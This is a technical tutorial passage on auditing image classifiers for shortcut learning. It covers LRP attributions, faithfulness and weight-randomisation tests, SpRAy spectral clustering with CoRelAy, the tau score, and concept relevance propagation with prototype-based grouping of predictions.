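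Normalisation makes attributions comparable between images. Dividing by the total is risky, because the total can be close to zero when large positive and negative values cancel. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is safer, and turns 3 and −2 into 0.6 and −0.4. Heatmap images are a poor substitute for the stored numbers. The code in Zennit's *Getting started* scales colours by the largest absolute value in each heatmap, so a weak attribution can look as vivid as a strong one. The image files also have only 256 colour levels.

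Anders and colleagues store the results in HDF5, a file format for large numerical arrays. If all images have the same size, the attributions form one array, ordered by sample, colour channel, height and width. If sizes vary, each image gets its own entry under an identifier. The same file holds the correct labels and the model's scores for every class, so an analyst can later find the wrong predictions without rerunning the model. A separate project file records the attribution method and whether the attributions explain the correct or the predicted class. It has no dedicated fields for epsilon, gamma, the pixel bounds or the canonizers, so these are best kept in their own settings file.

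For 10,000 images at four bytes per number, full attributions take about 6 gigabytes. Adding up the colour channels reduces this to 2 gigabytes, and grouping the pixels into 8 by 8 blocks reduces it further to 31 megabytes. The scores for 1,000 classes take another 40 megabytes.

Computing time is a smaller concern unless the analyst combines methods. SmoothGrad with LRP on ten noisy copies of each image takes about ten times as long as LRP alone. Attributions for internal units, which some grouping methods need, add little computing time because, as *AttnLRP* (2024) points out, gradient-based methods produce them for all layers in a single backward pass.

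Summing each image's attributions and plotting the totals in processing order can reveal problems before further analysis. If biases are set to zero and epsilon is small, each total should be close to the starting relevance. A sudden jump between two batches suggests that a setting changed during the run, and a few extreme totals may indicate cancelling contributions or a layer without a suitable rule.

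### Removing the most relevant patches

Correct totals do not show that an attribution is faithful. Quantus, a Python package by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, tests faithfulness and other properties. *XAI-Units* (2025) reports that Quantus has more than 30 built-in metrics and cites a survey that ranks Quantus and OpenXAI among the most popular toolkits of this kind. Quantus does not include datasets, so analysts supply their own model and images, as a check before clustering requires.

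*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists six groups of metrics in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Localisation metrics are poorly suited to a search for Clever Hans behaviour because they reward attributions that fall on the object. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, a faithful attribution highlights the watermark and gets a bad localisation score.

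The usual faithfulness test is a perturbation test, also known as pixel-flipping. It rests on the idea that removing truly relevant features should harm the prediction. One version works as follows:

1. Record the class score for the original image.
2. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their total relevance.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a neutral colour and record the new score.
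4. Continue down the ranking until most of the image is gone.
5. Start again with the original image and remove the patches in random order.

Suppose a model gives an image a score of 10 for "lighthouse". Removing patches in order of relevance lowers the score to 6, 3, 2 and 1, while removing them in random order lowers it to 9, 7, 4 and 1. The averages after removal are 3 and 5.25, so ordering by relevance removed important patches sooner than random ordering did. Testing 300 images with 20 removal steps in each order takes 12,000 model runs, or about a minute at 200 runs per second. Using several random orders per image makes the comparison more reliable.

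The test uses only the ranking of the patches, so it can't detect differences in attribution that leave the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example of a single unit, all four rules rank the first input above the second, so they would get identical results even though they give the second input different attributions. The z-plus rule gives it 0, although setting that input to zero would raise z from 1 to 3. A metric that compares the size of each attribution with the size of the change would separate the rules. Removing the first input lowers z by 3 and removing the second raises it by 2, which matches the basic rule exactly. But the basic rule also gives noisy results in deep networks, so success on one unit is weak evidence that a rule will work on a whole model.

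### Randomising the weights

The parameter-randomisation test checks whether attributions depend on what the network has learned. The analyst computes attributions for a sample of images, then replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers and computes the attributions again for the same images and classes. A measure such as rank correlation shows how similar the old and new attributions are. The analyst then randomises the second-to-last layer as well, and continues down to the first layer, recording the similarity each time.

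If the attributions still have a correlation of 0.9 with the originals when every weight is random, they mostly reflect the image, as an edge detector's output would. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so testing 300 images after randomizing each layer requires 4,800 new attributions, which take 24 seconds at 200 per second.

The analyst should randomise a copy of the model while no canonizer is active, or the new weights may be lost when the canonizer restores the old ones. Both attributions must be for the same class, since a random network will predict a different one. Taking absolute values can inflate the similarity, because two attributions that highlight the same edges with opposite signs then look alike.

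### The dispute over the tests

Researchers disagree about how much randomisation and perturbation tests can show. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) cites Binder and colleagues (2022) on the shortcomings of randomisation tests that start at the top of the network, and Brocki and Chung (2022) on artefacts in perturbation tests.

There are two reasons to be cautious about randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond most strongly to the same parts of the image as before, so even a faithful method should produce somewhat similar attributions. A method that produced only noise would also do very well on the test, because two maps of pure noise have a correlation near zero. Four of the critics, Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek, are long-standing developers of LRP and have an interest in which tests people trust, but the point about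 noise is simple arithmetic. High similarity after randomising the whole network is much stronger evidence against a method than passing the test is for it, since a pass is only weak evidence.

In perturbation tests, as in occlusion, part of the drop in the score may come from the unfamiliar grey patches. Patching in random order is a partial control, since it also creates grey patches, but patching in attribution order tends to put them in the middle of the object, where their unfamiliarity may lower the score more. Retraining on patched images would make the patches familiar, but the analyst would then be testing a different network.

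A poor test result, like an odd heatmap, may be due to either the attribution method or the model. *XAI-Units* addresses this "blame problem" by testing attribution methods in controlled settings where the model's behaviour is known, using models that range from small networks to language models. It is a good way to find faults in a method or its implementation, but it can't show that attributions are correct for a network whose behaviour is unknown.

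Another option is to check attributions on real inputs whose role is already fairly clear. Samek and colleagues did this with their network for answering questions about images, which had 93.3% accuracy on test data. For each of about 150,000 validation questions, they found the three most relevant words according to each method, then counted these words by type of question. In questions about whether two objects have the same shape, LRP ranked "shape" in the top three 5,534 times, more than any other word. Occlusion also put "shape" first, with 3,001 appearances. When they multiplied each input by its gradient, the most frequent words were "object", "the" and "thing". A network can hardly answer such questions reliably without using the word "shape", so these counts are reasonable evidence against multiplying inputs by gradients. They are weaker evidence that LRP was right about the images.

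More recent work tries to make the scores easier to interpret. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* introduces MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying which metrics are reliable. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes comparing an attribution's score with its inverse's score, and Quantus implements this for many of its metrics. There is still no agreed standard, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* describes the variety of evaluation practices as a significant barrier to standardisation. Two of Quantus's authors, Samek and Lapuschkin, also helped to develop Zennit, so independent evaluations would be useful.

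The tests are most useful for rejecting bad settings. If the attributions do no better than a random ordering, or barely change when all the network's weights are randomized, they are not worth clustering. If several combinations of rules pass, the analyst can choose between them on one sample and confirm the choice on another, since the best of many combinations may have scored highest by chance.

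The analyst should save the test result for each image, not just the average. In a sample of 300, a strategy used for 1% of predictions accounts for about three images, so the average would hardly change even if the attributions for that strategy were worthless. If the results are stored with the attributions in the same order, the analyst can later compare results between clusters and test more images from the small ones. If removing the highlighted patches in a cluster has no more effect than removing random ones, the cluster may well reflect a quirk of the attribution method rather than a strategy of the network.

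## Clustering attributions to find prediction strategies

Once the attributions have passed these tests, analysts group them. SpRAy, the clustering procedure that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, links each attribution map to the maps most like it and then looks for groups that have few links to the rest. Analysts usually run it on one class at a time, so that the software compares lighthouses only with other lighthouses, for example, and not with ships. This also saves time, because 10,000 maps require about 50 million pairwise comparisons when analyzed together but about 5 million when split into ten classes of 1,000.

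### From maps to a graph

The maps first need a common format. Besides the pooling and normalisation described earlier, Anders and colleagues mention padding maps of different sizes to the same shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues pooled by summing relevance over blocks, because this roughly preserves its location. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduced both the brain scans and the heatmaps to 2-millimetre resolution. Pooling also makes small shifts matter less. If a watermark moves by three pixels, its heatmap changes at almost every pixel along the edges of the letters, but most of the relevance stays in the same 8 by 8 block.

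The next choice is how to measure the distance between maps. Euclidean distance takes the difference between two maps at each position, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. This distance depends on the strength of the relevance as well as its pattern. Suppose three maps of two blocks each have relevance (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1). The first two highlight the same block but are 4 apart, while the first and third highlight different blocks and are only 1.41 apart. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute values turns the second map into (1, 0), so its distance from the first falls to zero. Anders and colleagues also mention the structural similarity index, which compares patterns in small windows of the image instead of single values.

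The software then builds a graph in which each map is a point, joined by edges to its k nearest neighbours. This relation isn't always mutual, because an unusual map's nearest neighbours may have many other maps closer to them. In the version that Anders and colleagues describe, two maps are joined if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and every edge has a weight of 1. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an alternative in which an edge between two maps at distance d has the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, maps at distance 1 get a weight of 0.61 and maps at distance 3 get 0.01.

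The value of k limits how small a group the method can isolate. In a group of m maps, each map has at most m − 1 neighbours inside the group. If k is 10, every map in a group of eight must also link to maps outside it, however distinctive the group's heatmaps are.

### Counting groups with the Laplacian

Suppose a class has six maps, of which three highlight a tower and three highlight a watermark. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of each map are the other two in its group, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two maps and a 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix D lists the number of edges of each map along its diagonal, here always 2. The Laplacian is L = D − A:

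```
 2  -1  -1   0   0   0
-1   2  -1   0   0   0
-1  -1   2   0   0   0
 0   0   0   2  -1  -1
 0   0   0  -1   2  -1
 0   0   0  -1  -1   2
```

This matrix reveals groups because the product vᵀLv, where v gives each map i a value vᵢ, equals the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all edges. The sum is zero only if every edge joins maps with equal values. Both (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) meet this condition because no edge runs between the triangles.

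An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that L multiplies by a single number, called its eigenvalue. Each separate group contributes one eigenvalue of zero. The six eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. The eigenvalues of 3 belong to eigenvectors that vary within a triangle, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which L turns into (3, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Real groups usually have some links between them. Suppose one extra edge joins map 3 to map 4, perhaps because both heatmaps also highlight some sky. The eigenvalues are now 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero because the graph is in one piece, but the largest jump, or eigengap, still comes after the second value, which again indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 is roughly (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). Its signs separate the two groups, and maps 3 and 4 have the values closest to zero.

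The gap can disappear even though the heatmaps stay the same. With k = 3, each map must have one neighbour from the other triangle. If the maps pair off, 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, the eigenvalues become 0, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The jump after the second value is now 1, smaller than the jump of 2 after the first, so an analyst using the eigengap would probably conclude that the class has a single strategy.

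Publications also use different Laplacians. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) uses a normalised version, which adjusts for the number of edges at each point. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, which makes them easier to compare between graphs. For the bridged triangles they are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The largest gap is in the same place, but a value of 0.4 means something different in each version, so a report should state which version it used.

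### From eigenvectors to clusters

The software keeps the eigenvectors with the q smallest eigenvalues and arranges them as columns. Each row then describes one map with q numbers instead of thousands of relevance values. These rows form the spectral embedding, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can group them. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance and always returns that many, even if the data have no groups. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN group points in dense regions and can leave outliers without a cluster.

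Running k-means directly on the heatmaps would be simpler than building a graph first. Delzer and Bender note that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explicitly justified using a graph, and suggest the reason may be that it can find clusters of irregular shape. Suppose a tower appears at many positions across a set of photographs, from the left edge to the right. The heatmaps then form a long chain in which neighbours are similar but the two ends have little in common. K-means would tend to split the chain, whereas a graph-based method can keep it in one cluster because neighbouring heatmaps are linked.

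Analysts usually plot the result with t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange the points in a plane and keep close neighbours together as far as possible. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied t-SNE to the similarities between maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies it to the spectral embedding instead, so that the groups of points in the plot match the cluster labels more closely. But the plot and labels then come from the same eigenvectors, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the clusters are real.

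The plots work well in simple cases. Delzer and Bender trained a model on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving everything else white. In the t-SNE plot for the zeros, the images formed two distinct clusters, one for predictions based on colour and one for predictions based on shape.

When there are few classes, an analyst can decide where to look first by reading the eigengaps one by one. Anders and colleagues recommend looking for small, dense clusters, because a strategy that applies to only a few images may rely on an incidental feature they share, such as the copyright watermark on some photographs of horses.

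### How CoRelAy assembles the steps

CoRelAy is the Python package that Anders and colleagues wrote for this work. Its basic unit is the processor, which carries out one operation, such as computing distances or running k-means. A pipeline is a template with a fixed order of tasks, each with a default processor. An analyst can replace the processor for one task without changing the others. A task can also restrict the type of processor it accepts, so an analyst can't put a clustering algorithm where the pipeline needs a distance function.

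The earlier preprint by Anders and colleagues contains a short example that starts from a ready-made spectral clustering pipeline and requests eight eigenvalues. It fills the clustering slot with a processor called Parallel, which passes the same embedding to t-SNE and to a series of k-means runs with different numbers of clusters. The name refers to the flow of data and doesn't mean that the runs use several processor cores at once. The caption gives 2 to 20 clusters, but the code stops at 19 because Python ranges exclude their upper limit. As printed, the example also fails because it imports NumPy as "np" but later calls it "numpy". Once corrected, it clusters 64 images of random noise, which an analyst would replace with stored attributions.

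CoRelAy uses hashing to avoid repeating computations when a setting changes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and even a tiny change in the data almost certainly produces a different code. Before running a processor, CoRelAy hashes the processor's input and parameters and looks for a result stored under that code. If it finds one, it loads it. Otherwise, it runs the processor and saves the output.

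Suppose an analyst has run the example and then adds a k-means run with 25 clusters. The inputs and parameters of the embedding and the earlier clusterings haven't changed, so CoRelAy loads those results and computes only the new clustering. If the analyst changes the number of eigenvalues from 8 to 16, the embedding and every step after it have to run again, because each step's input depends on the one before. New attributions make the whole pipeline run again. This protects the analyst from combining old clusters with new heatmaps, which is an easy mistake to make when files are named by hand.

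Only processors with a storage object save their results. In the example, the eigenvalue step, k-means and t-SNE have one, but the analyst would have to add one to save the pairwise distances. If the code identifying a stored result depends only on data and parameters, as Anders and colleagues describe, upgrading the underlying libraries would not change it. The cache could then return results from the old version, so it is safest to start a new cache file after an upgrade. Repeating a t-SNE run would also return the stored plot, even though t-SNE starts from random positions and a fresh run could look different. To test whether a plot is stable, the analyst has to change the random seed or switch off the cache.

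### Is a notebook enough?

There is a good case for using scikit-learn directly instead of CoRelAy, which takes its k-means and t-SNE from that library. Scikit-learn can also cache intermediate results. The 18 k-means runs need only a simple loop, and a reviewer can easily check a one-page notebook. Using scikit-learn directly also avoids depending on a small package that its developers might stop maintaining.

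Anders and colleagues reply that this takes extra programming, including the connection to their viewer, ViRelAy. They also argue that heavier tools such as Luigi and Apache Airflow, which can schedule thousands of jobs across many machines, add complexity for little benefit, because a SpRAy analysis usually fits on one machine even for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They don't support the argument with timings or a comparison of the code needed.

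Delzer and Bender's experience is better evidence that the connection to the viewer matters. They ran four clustering algorithms on their spectral embeddings, almost never got usable groups, and ended up outlining the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. If that is typical, the clustering call that is so easy to make in a notebook is the least useful part of the process, and the important part is getting many embeddings into a viewer with the right images attached.

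A notebook is enough for a first look at one class. CoRelAy is worth learning when an analyst has dozens of classes, expects to try many settings, or wants other people to inspect the results in ViRelAy.

### The tau score

Reading the eigengaps of 1,000 classes is tedious, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* proposes a score, τ (tau), that ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. It uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which clusters lie far apart compared with their internal spread. For each clustering of a class, the method gives a separability score R, and τ is the average of R over all the clusterings tried. Classes with a high τ are candidates for inspection.

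The second eigenvector of the bridged triangles, with values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, gives a simplified example. Divided into two clusters of three, the values have means of 0.85 and −0.85. The squared distances of these means from the overall mean add up to 1.46, and the squared distances of the six values from their own cluster's mean add up to 0.26. The ratio is 5.7. Dividing the values into three pairs gives a ratio of 3.2, and the average of the two is 4.4. (The published score uses the whole embedding and a normalisation, so real values of tau will differ.)

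A tau above zero is not evidence of separate strategies, because data with no groups can also score above zero. The same calculation on six evenly spaced values from 1 to −1 gives 1.1 for two clusters and 5.3 for three, an average of 3.2. Any set of points can be divided into clusters, and small clusters have little internal spread. Tau is useful only for comparing classes, and only if the analyst tried the same numbers of clusters for each.

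### What the CIFAR-10 check found

In the CIFAR-10 experiment from their 2026 article, described earlier, Anders and colleagues also tested whether tau rises when a model has learned a spurious cue. They paired each class with the one before it, and class 0 with class 9, to make ten two-class settings. In each setting, they trained one model on images with the 2 by 2 grey box in the top left corner of half the images of one class, and a control model on images without the box. They repeated this five times with different starting weights, for 100 models in total.

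The drop in test accuracy had shown that the models trained with the box relied on it in every setting. The researchers then computed attributions with Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox, clustered them with HDBSCAN in CoRelAy, and calculated tau for the class that had the box in training.

Anders and colleagues expected tau to be higher for these models than for the controls, but it was considerably higher only in some settings. They describe this result as in line with their expectations and call tau a "weak indicator" of Clever Hans behaviour. It is still a modest result for a screening tool, because every setting had a real cue that affected predictions, and in some settings the score barely reflected it.

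The check was also easier than real screening in some ways. It compared each affected model with a control that had learned the same class without the cue. An analyst has no such control and must compare different classes, whose scores can differ for harmless reasons. Photographs of ships, for example, may form neater clusters than photographs of frogs because ships are photographed from a few standard angles. The box also always appeared in the same corner and on half the images, whereas a natural cue may move around and affect only 1% of a class. But the box covered only 4 of 1,024 pixels, so images with a larger cue might separate more clearly.

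Tau is therefore reasonable for deciding which classes to inspect first, but not for declaring a class free of spurious cues. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes rely on such a cue, and a threshold on tau flags half of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. (These rates are invented, because the article shows its results as a scatter plot and gives no detection rate.) The analyst would have 120 classes to inspect, and 25 of them would be affected, compared with an average of six in 120 randomly chosen classes. The other 25 affected classes would remain among the 880 unflagged ones.

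The analyst can estimate how serious this problem is by inspecting a random sample of the low-scoring classes. If the analyst checks 60 of them carefully and finds no spurious cue, up to about 3/60, or 5%, of the low-scoring classes could still be affected, by the same rule of thumb used for random heatmaps.

### How well clusters match known groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder problem where they knew which cue each image carried. They used five image collections, most with 1,000 images in two classes, and trained networks that came to rely on a cue such as the boldness of a watermark. In a typical class of 500, 490 images had the usual form of the cue and 10 had the opposite form. They then tried to find those 10 images from the attributions. The table converts their reported percentages into numbers of images.

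| Class | Cue | Exceptions | Images in the group outlined | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark squares (synthetic) | Background brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bright squares (synthetic) | Background brightness | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Smiling faces | Boldness of a watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Faces that aren't smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Tissue with cancer, two versions | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 10 in each | 11 in each | 8 and 9 |
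| Blond and non-blond faces | Gender | 10 in each | No usable group | – |

Most of these results are quite good for an audit. Someone who opens the group of 12 smiling faces will see seven with an unusually faint watermark and could well notice the pattern. But a group in which 24 of 30 labels are wrong is nearly useless for correcting a model automatically, which was Delzer and Bender's purpose. Equal group sizes did not guarantee success either. Two hospitals had each supplied 250 images of healthy tissue, but only 71% of the images in one group and 65% in the other had the right label, compared with about 50% from guessing.

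These figures probably overstate what an analyst could achieve without already knowing the cue. Delzer and Bender outlined the groups by hand after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone unaware of the cue could reproduce the results. They suspect that the automatic algorithms failed because the groups differed so greatly in size. Only DBSCAN occasionally gave acceptable results.

Bender also helped develop a correction method that doesn't need group labels, and that method looks better when SpRAy does badly. But both authors work in the same Berlin research group as some of SpRAy's developers, so they are unlikely to have struggled for lack of expertise. The watermark result is the most surprising, since watermarks are the standard demonstration of SpRAy. In this experiment, every image had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which is a subtler difference than whether a watermark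 is present.

### False clusters and missed strategies

The plots can suggest groups that don't exist. T-SNE and UMAP mainly keep close neighbours together, so the size of an island and its distance from other islands mean little. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP tended to break the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. T-SNE more often arranged the images smoothly by the strength of the cue. A typical warning sign is an island that breaks up or merges with another when the random seed changes.

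One control is to repeat the plot with several seeds and settings. Delzer and Bender had the best results with a t-SNE perplexity of 10 to 70 (roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE tries to keep close) and with 5 to 60 neighbours in UMAP. Groups that were clearly separate in one plot were usually separate in the others. Another control is to make the same plot from an equal number of random points, drawn from a single cloud with a similar spread. If the random points form islands too, islands in the real plot are weak evidence of separate groups.

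Clusters may also depend on the settings of earlier steps, such as the number of neighbours, the number of eigenvectors or the distance. Delzer and Bender found that using few eigenvectors can isolate one dominant cue but may miss a cue made up of several features. The choice of layer mattered most. Attributions from a middle layer gave clearer groups for background brightness than those from layers near the output, but later layers were better for most of the other cues. A heatmap's appearance did not reliably indicate how well it would cluster, because some readable heatmaps of faces clustered badly and some poor-looking heatmaps of squares clustered very well.

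To check for this, an analyst can vary one setting at a time and measure how much a cluster changes. If the cluster has 12 images in one run and 14 in another, with 10 in both, the overlap is 10 out of 16, or 63%. A cluster that keeps most of its members over a range of settings is more trustworthy than one that appears only at k = 7. The report should give the whole range of settings tried, including those at which the cluster disappeared, because anyone who tries 50 combinations will probably find an interesting cluster in one of them.

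Conversely, the clustering may miss a real strategy if its cue appears in different places in different images. Suppose a watermark has all its relevance in one block, with a value of 1. The maps for two images are at distance 0 if the watermark is in the same block and √2 if it is in different blocks, however far apart the blocks are. Two entirely different cues in different blocks would also be √2 apart. The strategy then splits into one cluster per position, or its images are scattered among the others. Several clusters that share a visible feature in different places are a good sign of such a split.

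Coarser pooling helps if the cue moves only slightly. If the cue can appear anywhere, it works better to sum a deeper layer's attributions over all positions, which leaves one number for each channel (feature detector), and cluster those. Methods that group predictions by concepts develop this idea further. As a control, one can paste a cue that the model is known to use into one set of images at a fixed position and into another set at random positions, then cluster both sets. If the software recovers only the fixed cue, a lack of clusters in other data is not evidence that the model doesn't use moving cues.

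A more basic problem is that clusters may reflect the photographs instead of the model, as the edge detector example showed. The obvious control is to cluster the images themselves with the same settings. The Alzheimer's study ran spectral clustering on both the scans and the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the same with 941 frames from a game of Video Pinball, and found that clusters of the relevance maps separated important phases of play that were harder to see in clusters of the raw frames.

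If the same groups appear in both analyses, the cluster may or may not reflect a prediction strategy, because images with a watermark resemble each other whether or not the network uses it. A second control, based on the randomisation test described earlier, is to cluster attributions from a copy of the network with random weights. If the cluster is still there, it doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. If it disappears, the trained weights contribute to it, but the analyst still has to change the suspected cue to find out whether the predictions depend on that cue.

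Finally, one conspicuous group can keep SpRAy from finding another. In the tissue images, a few samples from one hospital, all healthy, had a black bar across part of the picture. In one version of the dataset, SpRAy separated these images but failed to find the groups based on colour. In the face images, it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these clusters as distractions because they were looking for particular cues, but an auditor would want to know about them. A network could well learn that a black bar means healthy tissue, although Delzer and Bender did not test whether theirs had. The best response is to record such a cluster as a candidate for testing, remove its images, and run the clustering again on the rest.

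## Grouping predictions by learned concepts

A heatmap shows which pixels contributed to a prediction, but not what the network recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its heatmaps for a young child, a young adult and a person over 60 all highlight the eyes. But the units inside the network responded to large irises in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person. Clustering the heatmaps would be unlikely to separate these strategies.

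Pixel-level clustering also makes the opposite mistake of splitting one strategy into several clusters when its cue moves around the image.

Both problems shrink if the analyst groups predictions by the total relevance of each channel, R_c = Σ R_(p,q,c), where p and q are the row and column. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one that responds to watermarks responds to them in any corner. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this replaces 150,528 pixel values with a list of 512 numbers. A watermark then produces nearly the same list wherever it appears. (Small differences remain, because VGG-16's dense layers treat positions differently.)

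Discarding the positions can also hide a cue. The blue padding around the aeroplane photographs in PASCAL VOC might well activate the same channel as blue sky, and then only its position at the border would distinguish the padding from sky. Running both kinds of clustering therefore makes sense.

### Relevance for one channel at a time

LRP already computes a relevance value for every internal unit on its way to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, adds a mask to this backward pass:

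R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is the contribution of input i to that unit, and z_j is the sum of these contributions. The mask m_j is 1 for units the analyst selected and 0 for the others in the same layer. In layers where the analyst selects nothing, relevance propagates as usual.

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 10 for "dog", and in one layer the relevance is 6 for a channel that responds to fur, 3 for one that responds to eyes and 1 for one that responds to grass. To see where the fur is, CRP sets the relevance of the other two channels to zero and propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels. If the rules conserve relevance, the heatmap for fur adds up to 6. The heatmaps for the three channels add up to the ordinary heatmap.

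In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlights the head. Achtibat and colleagues found that the most relevant channel responded to a dotted texture, which CRP located on the bird's torso. Other channels responded to red spots and black eyes. The ordinary heatmap cannot separate the colour of the red stripe on the head from the stripe's shape.

The channels have no names, so people have to look at example images to work out what each one responds to. Traditionally, these are the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick those in which the channel had the highest relevance, because a strong activation may have no effect on the output. For example, if the next unit adds an activation of 5 and subtracts twice an activation of 4, the sum is −3, which a ReLU turns into 0, so neither input contributes anything. In one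 layer of a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their relevance was only 0.111, according to the PyPI page for the method's software, *zennit crp*. For one group of VGG-16 channels, the most activating images suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant ones showed that the network used the channels for written characters.

### Running zennit-crp

The package zennit-crp builds on Zennit and uses its composites and canonizers. The user names a layer, a channel and an output class, and the package returns the conditional heatmap, along with the activations and relevance values of any layers the user chooses to record. A second component goes through a whole dataset and stores the best example images for every channel. According to the package's PyPI page, this takes 30 minutes for VGG-16 on the ImageNet test set with a Titan RTX graphics card.

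The backward pass starts at the output, so the values recorded in layers above the restricted one hold the relevance for the whole prediction, while those in layers below it hold only the part that passed through the selected channel. To rank all the channels of a layer by their importance for a class, the analyst should select only the class.

Version 0.6.0 has tutorials, but its documentation is unfinished, and the developers warn that its interfaces may change. Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a separate Julia implementation, and results on a small model could be checked against it.

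Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the extra detail helps people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around its images and another not to, then asked non-experts whether the border had affected a prediction. A separate group of 25 participants used each explanation method. Those who saw CRP explanations recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of those where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarse heatmaps, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients they were 53.7% and 49.7%, hardly better than guessing. The advantage is large for groups of this size, but participants knew which artefact to look for, which an auditor usually doesn't. Participants also rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

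### Channels with several uses

Many channels represent more than one concept. Achtibat and colleagues traced a watermark on an ImageNet photograph of a safe to a few channels in VGG-16, then looked for other classes in which one of them, channel 361, was highly relevant. The network used this channel to detect similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. It also used the channel to detect the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, which are valid evidence for those classes. Deleting channel 361 would remove part of the watermark shortcut but could also make the network worse at recognizing pumas. An analyst should therefore look at example images for each class separately before naming a channel.

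One concept can also spread over several channels. Four channels in another VGG-16 layer all responded to buttons and keys, but the network used them to tell similar objects apart. In images of remote controls, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. In images of laptops, the pattern was almost the reverse. Merging such channels would shorten the list of concepts, but it is safer to compare their relevance first, because channels with similar activations are not necessarily interchangeable.

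### Strategies as combinations of concepts

Once every prediction has a list of channel relevances, an analyst can look for combinations that recur. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, call their procedure prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). They collect the lists for all training images of a class and fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points:

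p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here ν is the list of relevances for one prediction. Each cloud has a share λ of the predictions, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. The analyst reads each cloud's mean, called a prototype, as a prediction strategy. The software assigns a new prediction to the cloud under which it is most probable, and log p(ν) measures how typical the prediction is for the class. The difference ν − μ shows which concepts the prediction uses more or less than its prototype. Anders and colleagues name PCX and SpRAy as pipelines that analysts can build in CoRelAy.

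Take a network that recognises flamingos by three concepts and has two prototypes, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Prototype A, close-up | Prototype B, bird in water | New prediction | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Red colour | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Water | 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Suppose each concept has a variance of 1 in both clouds and the concepts vary independently. The squared distance of the new prediction is (−1)² + (−3)² + 5² = 35 from A and 0² + (−2)² + 2² = 8 from B. A Gaussian's density is proportional to exp(−distance²/2), so the prediction is e^13.5, or about 730,000, times as probable under B. The network processed this image as a flamingo in water, with less red and more water than usual. About 5% of the predictions in a cloud of this shape are at least this far from the mean, so an analyst might look at the image but has no strong reason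 to worry.

A prediction of (0, 0, 9) has a squared distance of 50 from B and 105 from A. Practically no prediction from either cloud would lie that far out. This one does because the network predicted "flamingo" from water alone.

The covariance matrix can change these results. In photographs taken from further away, the bird shows less red and the picture contains more water. If the two concepts have a correlation of −0.8 in cloud B, the squared distance of the first prediction drops from 8 to 4.4, and about 22% of predictions lie at least that far out. A prediction with 2 more than usual of both red and water would have a squared distance of 40, although neither value is unusual by itself.

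### An ordinary prediction can still be wrong

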